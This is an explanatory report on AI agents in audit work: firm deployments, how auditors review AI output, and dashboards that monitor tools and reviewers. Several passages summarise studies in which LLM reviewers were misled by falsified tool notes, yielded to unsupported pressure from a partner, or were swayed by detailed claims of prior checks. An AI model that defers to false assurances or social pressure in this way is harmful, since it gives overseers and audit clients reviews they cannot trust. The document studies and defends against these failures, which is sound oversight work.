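In April 2026, EY announced that it was building AI agents into the software that 130,000 of its staff use on 160,000 audits (EY, 2026). It expects the agents to support every audit activity by 2028. For now they mostly do administrative work. Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits* describes agents that assign tasks, request information, draft review notes and summarise documents. EY planned to add comparing documents with outside evidence and drafting standard working papers later in the year. Human review matters more for these added tasks, because a wrong comparison can become audit evidence, while a colleague will usually notice a task assigned to the wrong person.

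Michel Porter, EY's global analytics leader, says that the firm tests accuracy before release, and that one person prepares and another reviews work that involves the agents (Accounting Today, *EY leverages AI for audit*, 2026). EY told Alkan that it also monitors the tools for drift, a change in the data or the tool that makes earlier performance figures unreliable. Porter estimates that AI speeds up the firm's assurance work by 125% to 150%. None of these statements includes an error rate or the share of outputs that reviewers corrected.

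The one outside measurement of EY's audits is the 2025 inspection report from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator. The firm's rate of findings was 5%, down from 28% a year earlier. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI. The global rollout of the agents came after 2025, so it can't explain the improvement. The inspections also did not separate the effect of AI from that of training or redesigned work.

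KPMG, another of the four, tested agents throughout an audit. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the firm ran more than 100 agents alongside its conventional audit of a large listed company. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. People set the agents' objectives, supplied information from earlier audits and checked the work throughout. They also signed off on the results, according to *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026). In one case, an auditor had to step in because an agent had failed to match regulations with the company's documents.

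Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that the agents' work agreed with the normal audit "in most cases" and sometimes went deeper (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). She told the Financial Times that the system could not yet handle thousands of audits. The firm plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits.

Running both audits side by side is a sound design because a failure by the agents does not harm the real audit. But the reports of the trial contain no error rates or hours, and agreement with the conventional audit does not prove accuracy, since both audits could miss the same misstatement. People also corrected the agents during the trial, so the result reflects the agents and their reviewers together.

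The larger trial could produce better evidence if KPMG counted the problems found by each audit and by both. For example, if the conventional audit finds 20 problems, the agents find 18, and 15 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, assuming the two audits are independent. Together they find 23, so they miss about one. However, the agents received information from earlier audits and probably miss some of the same problems as the auditors, in which case the true number missed would be higher.

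Public auditors have used simpler designs for longer. Brazil's federal audit court uses a system called Alice, which reads newly published tender documents and emails auditors about possible irregularities. The auditors then decide whether to investigate. The main advantage of this design is that the court can act before the government signs a contract. However, auditors review only the tenders that Alice flags, so the court can't tell from the number of alerts or corrected tenders how many irregular tenders Alice missed. To estimate that, it would need to check a random sample of tenders without alerts.

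### A second AI as the first reviewer

A firm can reduce its human reviewers' workload by having a second AI system review the output first. The FRC lists this as a design option and suggests using a different model, or at least giving the same model different priorities, so that the second system is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

The value of a second AI depends on its task. In the payments example, suppose it rereads the 585 flags and clears 80% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. People would then have 180 flags left to review. This would save 135 hours but miss nine errors, or one error for every 15 hours saved. Suppose instead that it searches the 9,415 unflagged payments, finds half of the ten missed errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct payments. It would add 475 flags and 158 hours of review to catch five errors, or about 32 hours for each.

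These figures assume that the second AI judges each payment on its merits. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether AI reviewers do this when shown another tool's findings. They asked language models to find security flaws in 916 pairs of code functions, each pair containing a flawed and a repaired version. The study compared six conditions, one without notes and five with different notes from a code-analysis program. The researchers falsified some notes to indicate that a missing safety check was present, and others to indicate that an existing check was missing.

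False assurances did more harm than false alarms, lowering the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The pattern held on average in a repeat test with seven new models.

Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the improvement did not persist on new data. The researchers got better results when they first had the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showed it which claims had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model and by about half as much for a second, where the gain was not statistically significant.

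A function contains everything the model needs to check the note, whereas a risk score cannot be checked on its own. Even so, the result for code is relevant to audit planning, because a second AI that sees a low risk score first may accept that assurance too easily. It is therefore better to have the second AI assess the evidence without the score and compare the two results afterwards. If it is allowed to clear flags, people should check a random sample of the ones it clears.

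An AI reviewer may also yield to pressure from people. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, tested nine language models acting for a senior audit associate. In one of six invented cases, a client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay. The auditors had expected $1.95 million, and the client's documents justified only half of the difference, so the evidence supported $1.4 million. After the model gave its own estimate, it received a message from the partner in charge, a colleague or the client's finance chief that called the estimate too high or too low without offering evidence. Across all the cases, the models gave 6,480 replies to such messages and to a neutral request for confirmation.

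No model significantly lowered its estimate when the client asked, although earlier experiments had found that human auditors often yield to clients. Only two models, both open-weight, lowered their estimates when the partner asked. When models did yield, it was mostly to requests from the partner or colleague for a higher, more cautious estimate. The higher estimate would look prudent in the audit file, but the evidence supported it no better than a lower one.

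Some messages hinted that the associate might get a promotion or a job with the client. These hints made the models yield less, and most models escalated the matter to someone more senior. Nearly all escalated when the hint came from the client, but only some did when it came from the partner. Wang recommends that firms test each model before using it, because the models differed most where professional rules leave room for judgement.

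The experiment used short cases and a single challenge, so it can't show what happens when a partner repeats the same objection for a week. A firm can protect itself with little effort by saving the AI's first estimate before anyone comments on it and requiring evidence with any request to change it.

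## Designing the review so that auditors check AI output

A control point stops the software until a person approves its work, but it doesn't ensure that the person checks the work closely. To learn when auditors check closely, researchers give several groups the same invented case and change one detail, such as who made a chart or whether advice came from an AI system. Auditors don't follow up on warnings from tools they had no part in building, but they also discount good advice because it came from an AI system.

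### Warnings that auditors noticed and left alone

In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) asked 173 auditors in the Netherlands, who had an average of four and a half years' experience, whether an invented company's sales figure looked reasonable. Sales were growing, in line with earlier years, the budget and the industry. But other measures, such as the number of customers and employees, had fallen sharply, a pattern that earlier research had found in companies that committed fraud. The case also put the auditors under pressure, with the budgeted hours nearly gone and a filing deadline close.

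The researchers randomly assigned the auditors to groups. One group helped develop a set of charts. They wrote down which data they would use, read that they had spent many hours on the work, and drew one chart that contained no warning. Another group learned that a colleague called Sam had made the charts. Others got Sam's charts with a memo on how many hours Sam had spent finding, collecting and checking the data. All these groups then saw the same five charts, one of which showed the falling figures.

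| Group | Called for more testing | Would raise the warning with the client or their own manager |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to develop the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The observed gap in calls for more testing was 28 percentage points, but the first two groups had only about 35 auditors each, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 50 points.

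The groups responded differently to the falling figures, but they did not differ significantly in how often they noticed them or in how reliable they thought the charts were. A bigger or redder warning would therefore probably not have helped. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in response to psychological ownership, the feeling that a test is one's own. Auditors who had helped develop the charts rated this feeling 4.7 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for those who inherited them.

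The memo took about 90 seconds longer to read than the plain message about Sam, and it clearly increased the share of auditors who would raise the warning. Its effect on calls for more testing was not statistically significant in the 2023 draft, although NC State (2025), announcing the published study, presents the 34% as "substantially better". The memo's benefit appeared only among auditors who scored high on an empathy test, where the share raising the warning rose from 11% to 55%. Among the others, it rose from 33% to 38%. These subgroups are small, but a firm shouldn't count on a memo to work for everyone.

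Another group received the same data without charts, and 53% of them would have raised the warning, a higher share than among those who received a colleague's charts.

Li and colleagues expect the effect to extend from charts to AI tools, which most auditors will inherit from a central team, but they did not test this. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, ran an experiment with an automated tool. Auditors were less sceptical of the tool's work than of the same work by a member of their team. An exercise that put them in the habit of arguing against claims reduced this difference.

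Frequent false alarms also reduce scepticism. In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found low scepticism towards a data tool's warnings when more of them were false. Auditors would find it hard to stay sceptical when using the payments tool in the earlier example, where more than five in every six flags were false.

### How an impressive tool sways judgement

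Auditors also respond to what they think their supervisor wants, and a tool's reputation can strengthen that response. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 external auditors judged whether a client had reasonably valued one of its business units. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the client's analysis that made the value too high.

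Some auditors read that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and others read that the partner thought they had not been sceptical enough. The researchers also described the analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who were told the tool was more sophisticated gave more weight to evidence that suited the partner, but those who were told it was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description made no difference.

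The researchers explain the first result as a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others. They think fear of missing a misstatement outweighed the halo when the partner asked for more scepticism. A firm can apply both results without adding review time by keeping sales language such as "advanced" and "market-leading" off the review screen and having partners say that they want to hear about doubtful scores. Gies College of Business (2025) reports a similar finding from another study, in which a firm's description of an AI tool's ability to adapt influenced how much people relied on it.

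### Good advice that auditors discounted

An auditor who distrusts an AI system may end up trusting the client instead. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 170 auditors examined the money a bank had set aside for loans that borrowers might not repay. The audit firm's specialist had concluded the amount was too low. For some auditors the specialist was a team of people, and for others it was an AI system. Both groups received the same evidence and the same description of the specialist's accuracy.

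Auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI system rather than a human specialist, but only if the bank's own method looked highly structured, with estimates updated uniformly from detailed market data. In the less structured version, the bank relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts, and auditors treated evidence from the AI system and the human specialist alike. A structured method can still be biased, and the bank had chosen the market data itself. An audit planner might make the same mistake by dismissing a high AI score for a department that keeps tidy risk registers.

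In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) examined whether the aversion comes from how experienced auditors see themselves. The auditors ranked their own skills, mostly putting analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. They then wrote about either their weakest or their strongest skills. Next, they considered a valuation in which the client had proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a present value. A specialist always objected to the rate, but relied on AI more heavily in some versions than in others.

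In one experiment, auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also thought the specialist less competent, although the qualifications and conclusion were the same. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice. In a second experiment, which added a neutral writing task, auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than the neutral group did. Writing about one's strengths in this way, called self-affirmation, takes a few minutes. The researchers also suggest calling AI training "skill building", because "upskilling" can imply that people lack expertise (Moone, 2026, *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*).

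Because the specialist's advice was good in every version, the experiments can't show whether self-affirmation helps auditors tell good AI advice from bad or just makes them accept more of both. A firm whose auditors already approve all AI output therefore has no reason to try self-affirmation.

The two kinds of error seem to conflict, since auditors were too lenient with automated work in Peters's experiment and too hard on AI evidence in the others. Both could occur because auditors favour whatever lets them finish without a dispute. Accepting a procedure that a tool has completed saves them work, and discounting AI evidence that contradicts the client avoids an argument. The sophistication experiment also fits this explanation, because the tool's reputation mattered only when the partner wanted an easier audit. No experiment has tested the explanation directly.

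### Why lower trust can make audits worse

Suppose a tool sorts 100 departments into "audit" and "leave out", and gets 85 right. A reviewer who accepts everything leaves 15 mistakes. The office then warns its reviewers that AI is often wrong, without giving them any better way to spot errors, and they overturn 30 of the decisions more or less at random. On average they correct 4.5 mistakes and create 25.5 new ones:

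15 − 4.5 + 25.5 = 36 mistakes

A reviewer who can tell right answers from wrong ones might overturn only 15 decisions, 10 wrong and 5 right. That leaves 10 mistakes. A good design therefore has to help the reviewer make that distinction.

Discounting the tool's advice does more harm when that advice mostly warns of problems. In the experiments on valuations, the AI evidence pointed to an error in the client's favour, so auditors who discounted it because they distrusted AI were less sceptical of the client and accepted more of its figure.

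### Recording a judgement before seeing the tool's answer

A reviewer who sees "risk score: 46" at the top of a file before reading any evidence may look only for reasons why 46 is about right. If the screen hides the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, the reviewer has to examine the evidence first and can then compare that judgement with the score.

According to the research that Liu and Gao review, people over-rely on an AI recommendation less often when they must decide before seeing it. That research did not involve auditors. The Dutch study offers an indirect comparison, because its auditors without charts had to form a view from the data. They opened the raw data 73% more often than the auditors who had helped to develop charts, and spent 42% longer on the material (about 12.6 minutes instead of 8.9). Yet the two groups were about equally likely to act on the warning,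 so the extra time brought no advantage over using charts that auditors felt were their own.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, make this the first step of a proposed review procedure. They warn that a mistaken first estimate can itself become an anchor, and an auditor who has written down a view may defend it against better advice. They have not tested the procedure on accountants. The experiment they outline would compare unaided judgement, AI advice, advice with required checks, and checks followed by a chance to challenge the model. Every participant would record a first estimate, so the experiment could not show whether recording one helps.

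The reviewer can record a range instead of a single figure, which leaves more room to change position. If this takes three minutes per department, it adds two hours to the year's planning for the 40 departments near the cut-off, or ten hours for all 200. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found in a study with 71 auditors that AI suggestions can narrow auditors' own exploration, so it also makes sense to ask reviewers what they would look for in a department.

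### Evidence before the conclusion, and reasons that are easy to check

Many tools show the score first and put the reasons behind a button. Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, cite earlier research in which experts were unlikely to look at a system's explanations even when these were available. If the tool shows the evidence first, reviewers at least see it on the way to the score, and they read it before they know which conclusion it is supposed to support. The information is the same, so changing the order adds almost no time unless reviewers would otherwise have skipped the evidence. None of the experiments on auditors isolates the effect of this order, so the case for it rests on this reasoning and on how little time it adds.

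There is more evidence on what an explanation should contain. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers the case of an insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The audit firm's specialist, either a human team or an AI system, estimated $588 million. The insurer's figure was lower mainly because it forecast less driving. A brief version of the specialist's report outlined the method and assumptions, and a more specific version added the factors behind the driving forecast. The managers then proposed how much to add to the insurer's figure.

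| Specialist's report | Average increase proposed, AI system | Average increase proposed, human team |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | $12.76m | $19.20m |
| More specific | $16.66m | $15.74m |

Managers who received the brief report relied significantly less on the AI system than on the human team. With the specific report, the source made no significant difference. The evidence that specificity changed reliance on each source is weaker, since the rise in reliance on the AI system was only marginally significant and the fall in reliance on the human team was not significant. The experiment measures reliance rather than accuracy, because the right figure depends on how much people will drive.

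A more detailed explanation can reduce algorithm aversion, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing. The research that Liu and Gao review found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reviewer would have to redo the analysis to check the statement "The department shows several patterns associated with elevated procurement risk". "The department cancelled nine of its 40 tenders" is easy to check if a link opens the tender register at the right entries.

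The tool should link each claim to the exact cell or sentence in the source. Huang and colleagues tested a search for 18 figures in the annual reports of three banks. The search ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. But a reviewer who lands on the right page still has to find the right row, year and currency. If each claim takes a minute or two to check with an exact link, a reviewer can check five in ten minutes or less.

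### Giving auditors a part in building the tool

Auditors who helped choose a tool's inputs know what it leaves out, and they may feel more responsible for following up its warnings. The Dutch study suggests that a little involvement can be enough, because the auditors who "developed" the charts had only answered three questions, read a description of hours of work they had not done, and drawn one chart. Without lengthening individual reviews, an audit office could hold a half-day meeting each year where reviewers propose risk factors and examine cases the tool got wrong.

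In *Control issues*, Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) studied how giving auditors input into an AI system affects their reliance on it. According to Huang and colleagues, the effect depended on the auditors' external locus of control, or how much they believe that outside forces, not their own actions, determine what happens to them. Input is therefore unlikely to affect all auditors in the same way.

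Auditors who feel ownership of a tool because they helped to build it might also be slower to doubt it when it misses a problem. The Dutch study was not designed to detect this, because its charts contained a real warning, so auditors who cared about them reached a better decision. Letting reviewers choose which factors the tool considers is safer than letting them adjust individual scores, because adjustments would mix their judgement with the tool's output and make it impossible to compare the two.

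### Holding reviewers to account for their reasons

A firm that judges reviewers by results teaches them that asking questions is risky. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, confirmed an earlier finding that evaluators reward audit staff whose scepticism uncovers a misstatement but penalise appropriate scepticism that finds none. Their attempt to reduce the penalty failed. With the payments tool, a reviewer who follows up every flag would face the penalty about 85% of the time.

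Barr-Pulliam and colleagues tested whether consistently rewarding scepticism, whatever it turns up, helps when false alarms are frequent. A supervisor can apply this idea simply by grading a reviewer's reasons before fieldwork begins, when nobody knows the outcome. Reading a sample of 20 reasons at three minutes each takes an hour.

The design of the review form can discourage auditors from correcting AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people, not specifically auditors, checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. An audit office creates the same obstacle if it requires a written reason for every override but accepts approvals with one click. It should ask for a reason of the same length in both cases.

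### Rotating reviewers

A reviewer who has approved the same tool's scores for three years may have stopped expecting errors and may not want to admit having missed one. A newcomer has no past approvals to defend. However, none of these experiments tested rotation, and the Dutch results point to a possible drawback, because a newcomer inherits everything. Newcomers also lack the local knowledge that led the reviewer in the purchasing example to the roads department.

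An office could keep its regular reviewers and have a colleague from another team repeat a tenth of the reviews without seeing the first decision. For 40 departments at 20 minutes each, the repeat reviews would take 80 minutes in total. A regular reviewer who changes posts should leave a memo on how the tool works and where it has failed.

### Skill and motivation over time

All these designs depend on a reviewer who could do the work without the tool. The FRC recognises that losing human expertise is a risk to audit firms, but its guidance does not cover that risk. Experienced auditors can lose their skill when they stop practising, and beginners may not develop it if they never do the work. Seethamraju and Hecimovic describe research from other settings in which people could no longer do a task themselves after their system stopped working. In another study they cite, novices who had to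 explore on their own found more weaknesses in an organisation's controls than novices who relied on a system.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic also interviewed 14 people, mostly partners and managers at large audit firms. The firms limited AI tools to narrow tasks, trained junior staff and generally made the tools optional, though managers had to explain not using one. The interviewees believed that these measures kept decisions in auditors' hands, but firm leaders are not the best judges of that, and the study did not measure anyone's skill. It found that early-career auditors may mistake skill with the tool for skill in auditing, a danger that a firm could easily miss. Liu and Gao cite a similar result from other office work, where people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

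*Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI*, a study of junior auditors in Sweden, concludes that updated standards are not enough. What the firm encourages day to day influences whether juniors develop their own judgement or gradually defer to the tool. Managers can also discourage learning without meaning to. Poole Thought Leadership (2026) reports that managers considered auditors more competent if they had previously consulted data specialists, but relied less on the analyses those auditors later produced on their own. Auditors who notice this may stop asking specialists for help.

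Using AI may also reduce auditors' motivation. Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on this in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* In the first, junior auditors would either complete a task on loan losses themselves or instruct a generative AI tool to do it, then answer questions that measure their motivation and how carefully they think. In the second, more senior auditors would do the same and then take on a separate audit task, to test whether using AI lowers the quality of later work. Some of them would first rank reasons for finding work satisfying, as a possible remedy. The proposal has no results yet. Peters's earlier experiment found no evidence of a similar effect, a loss of vigilance in the tasks that followed automated work.

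Until there are results, an office can keep its reviewers in practice by having them assess some units without the tool. Doing this for 20 of the 200 purchasing departments, at 45 minutes each, would take 15 hours a year.

### A review screen for one proposed audit

The following screen combines these choices for the state audit office that oversees 200 purchasing departments. It adapts Huang and colleagues' sequence, placing the evidence before the conclusion, and adds a request for a counter-argument based on Peters's exercise. No one has tested this combination. The screen shows the 20 departments in the proposed plan mixed in random order with the 20 ranked next, so the reviewer can't tell which ones the tool selected.

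| Step | What the screen shows | What the reviewer enters | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | Spending, tenders, cancellations, contract extensions and complaints over three years; findings of the last audit; the date of each source and any gaps | Nothing | 4 |
| 2. First judgement | A blank form beside the evidence | Audit or leave out, the chance of a serious finding as a range, and the main reason | 3 |
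| 3. The tool's reasons | Each claim behind the score, with a link to the exact record | "Supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell" for each claim | 6 |
| 4. The tool's conclusion | Score, rank and proposed hours; missing information; what would change the result; the reviewer's first judgement | Nothing | 1 |
| 5. Challenge | Three questions: what evidence did only one of you use, where does your reasoning differ, and what is the best argument against your present view? | A sentence or two for each | 4 |
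| 6. Decision | "Approve", "change" and "hold", with none selected in advance and the same box for a reason | A decision, a reason and a signature | 2 |

The next department in the queue, parks, cancelled nine of its 40 tenders last year. The reviewer remembers that the state froze spending that spring. She enters a 5% to 15% chance of a serious finding, chooses "leave out" and gives the freeze as her reason. The screen saves her entry and locks it.

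The tool then shows its three reasons. The first is the nine cancellations, which she marks as supported. The second is that parks reissued six of the nine tenders within a month and gave all six contracts to the same company, which she confirms in the records. The third is that two bidders shared an internet address. The link leads to a log entry for a business centre that houses 30 companies, so she marks the claim as not supported.

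The fourth step shows that the tool gave parks a score of 71, ranked it 12th and proposed a 250-hour audit. When the software recalculates the score without the rejected claim, the score falls to 66 and parks drops to 16th, which still puts it in the plan. The screen also shows that the tool had no data on how many companies were qualified to bid.

In her answers, she writes that the freeze explains the cancellations but not why one company won every reissued tender. She adds that the best argument against an audit is that this company may be the only qualified one in the area. She chooses "change", which keeps the audit but cuts it to 150 hours on the six contracts. The audit will start by checking who else could have bid. The log records her first judgement, the rejected claim and the final decision, and the software returns the other 100 hours to the plan.

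## Building dashboards that monitor the tool and its reviewers

The signed decision on parks adds one entry to the log. A single entry can't show whether the tool ranks departments well, or whether the reviewer would have noticed a worse mistake. A dashboard combines many entries so that people can check both. When the UK's regulator looked for this kind of monitoring at the largest audit firms, it found almost none.

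### What the largest UK firms did not measure

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve and maintain their automated tools. No firm formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used their more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. They generally had no performance indicators for the tools, although one firm reported usage against targets. Usage is a poor guide to quality because a team can use a tool often and still misread its output.

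All six firms tested tools before release. Most then retested a tool only when it changed, and typically relied on its owner to notice that a change called for a new test. But a tool can get worse when the data it reads change, even if the tool itself does not. One firm required a test at least every three years.

The review describes the firms' practices in mid-2024. It did not cover generative AI, as Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) notes. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms were using generative tools to perform audit procedures by July 2026, although the FRC's inspectors had seen only limited use on the audits they examined.

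Since then the FRC has produced advice but no new measurements. Its March 2026 guidance suggests that firms monitor the quality and consistency of a tool's outputs, its patterns of failure and its effect on audit quality, but does not require this. The Dutch regulator has also called for monitoring. The FRC now plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. Its November guidance deals instead with the independence of auditors who use technology (Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

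Board Agenda reports that the FRC will carry out fewer formal inspections and rely more on firms' own quality systems. A firm that doesn't measure its tools is therefore less likely to learn of a problem from an inspector.

### Measures of the plan, the tool and the reviewers

A dashboard needs separate measures for the plan, the tool and the reviewers. If it measures only the plan, a poor tool can go unnoticed for years because alert reviewers correct its errors, and the plan can also look sound when reviewers have stopped reading the output of a good tool.

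| What it measures | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Coverage of high-risk units | Expected loss of the units in the plan ÷ expected loss of all units |
| Plan | Hours used | (Hours spent + hours still needed) ÷ hours available |
| Tool | Precision | Flags that proved right ÷ flags followed up |
| Tool | Missed problems | Share of problems in a random sample of unflagged items × number of unflagged items |
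| Tool | Calibration | Serious findings ÷ sum of the predicted probabilities, for audited units |
| Tool | Drift | Change in the spread of inputs or scores since testing, and changed answers on a fixed set of old cases |
| Reviewers | Override rate | Overrides ÷ outputs reviewed |
| Reviewers | Review time | Median minutes, and the share of reviews below a set minimum |
| Reviewers | Seeded errors caught | Seeded errors rejected for the right reason ÷ seeded errors shown |
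| Reviewers | False rejections | Known correct outputs rejected ÷ known correct outputs shown |

In the six-unit organisation, the plan to audit grants, IT access and treasury covers 510 of a total expected loss of 860, or 59%. This figure depends on the tool's own scores, so it can look good even when the plan leaves out a unit like the roads department. The dashboard should also show how many units have gone five years without an audit and what the random audits found.

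Total hours spent can make a team look on schedule in the middle of the year when it is heading for an overrun. Suppose the same team has spent 500 of its 1,000 hours by the end of June, all on the grants audit, which had a budget of 400. IT access and treasury still need 600 hours, so the forecast is 1,100 hours, or 110% of what the team has.

Missed problems are the hardest to measure. The payments tool leaves 9,415 payments unflagged each month, or 112,980 a year, and the team checks 300 of them a month. Suppose the year's 3,600 checks find four wrong payments:

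112,980 × 4 / 3,600 = about 126 missed payments

The tool caught 1,080 wrong payments over the year, so its estimated recall is 1,080 / (1,080 + 126), or 90%. The estimate of 126 missed payments is based on only four cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 34 to 321. That puts recall between 77% and 97%. The dashboard should show this range, because 90% alone would look much more certain than it is.

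As an example of a calibration check, suppose the state audit office has audited 60 departments in three years, and the tool gave each a 30% chance of a serious finding. If those probabilities were right, the expected number of serious findings would be 18, and the actual number would fall between 11 and 25 about 95% of the time. If auditors made 27 serious findings, the tool is probably setting its probabilities too low. The office should exclude departments that reviewers added from this check, since they were chosen for reasons the score doesn't include.

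Drift calls for two tests. To detect a change in the data, the team can compare how scores were distributed when it tested the tool with how they are distributed now. One common measure, the population stability index, uses the share of units in each score band:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If low, medium and high scores made up 60%, 30% and 10% of units at testing and now make up 45%, 35% and 20%, the index is 0.12. By a widely used rule of thumb, a shift below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 is serious. The index can't distinguish a faulty data feed from a real increase in departments' risk, so a person has to investigate the cause.

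To detect changes in the tool, the team keeps perhaps 200 old cases with known answers and reruns them every month and after every update. This matters most for language models, because an outside supplier may change the model. The cases stay the same, so the team can trace any new pattern of answers to the tool, after allowing for the small variation between a language model's runs.

Review time is mainly useful for spotting reviews that were too short. A reviewer who knows a department may need ten minutes where the parks review took 20, but nobody can check three linked records in 90 seconds. A very long time may only mean that the reviewer took a break. Recording whether the reviewer opened the evidence also helps.

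### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose that 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Reviewer B rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. Their override rates are:

A: 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13%

B: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 33%

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and differ only in how much doubt they need before they reject one. A manager who sees only these rates might wrongly conclude that B distrusts the tool or that A has stopped checking.

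Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two things. Suppose each output causes the reviewer some measurable amount of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average than right ones, but the two overlap because some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The distance between the two averages is called d′ ("d-prime"). The decision threshold is the level of doubt above which the reviewer rejects an output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes d′ as how far apart flawed and sound work look, and the threshold as where the overseer draws the line.

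If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, both quantities follow from the two rejection rates. Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

A: z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.8

B: z(0.90) − z(0.30) = 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.8

Reviewer A rejects an output when the doubt is at least 1.28 units above the average for right outputs, and B when it is at least 0.52 above. A reviewer with a d′ of zero can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. Reviewer C, who rejects 13% of outputs at random, has a d′ of zero but the same override rate as A. In 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, A catches 35 of the errors and C catches six or seven.

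Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the same 1,000 outputs, B catches ten more errors than A but rejects 190 more correct outputs. B's threshold is therefore better if one missed error does more harm than 19 needless rejections. That is plausible when a missed error could leave a fraud undetected, and less so when each needless rejection sends a taxpayer another letter. A manager who wants A to behave more like B can ask A to reject more outputs, but raising d′ takes other changes, such as better evidence on the screen or more training.

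The same distinction applies when an AI system does the reviewing. Chen and colleagues gave five language models 19 compliance tasks in which another AI's recommendation was either correct or contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks that the other AI had supposedly made. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors, whatever the account contained. But as the account became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A dashboard that counted only planted errors caught would have shown a near-perfect score for that model.

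### How many seeded errors are enough

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among the outputs to measure whether reviewers catch it. On the parks screen, it might be a claim that the department reissued six tenders when the records show two. Some seeds should make a risky department look safe, since reviewers are less inclined to question low scores. The office also needs outputs that someone has verified as correct, because it can't calculate d′ from errors alone. A seed should count as caught only if the reviewer gives the actual mistake as the reason. Chen and colleagues made the same check and found that their models had identified the right problem in 98% of their catches.

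Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeded errors, or 70%. By the Wilson method, which suits small samples, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The office can't tell whether its reviewers miss nearly half of such errors or fewer than a fifth. If another team catches 34 of 40, or 85%, the difference could still be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side of 70% would take roughly 320 seeded errors.

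Airports have far more experience with this method than audit offices. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer reacts. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such events from 728 officers at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The machines projected a threat into roughly 3% of bags. Officers who caught more projected threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure real vigilance, at least when people look at thousands of similar pictures.

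Buser and colleagues also worked out how many events a fair individual score needs. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not chance. About 100 events per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them. The standard formula for a test that is *k* times as long is:

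new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If audit reviewers' scores behaved like the officers', 40 seeds each would give a reliability of 0.48, so more than half of the variation between reviewers' scores would be due to chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which would take about 170 seeds per reviewer.

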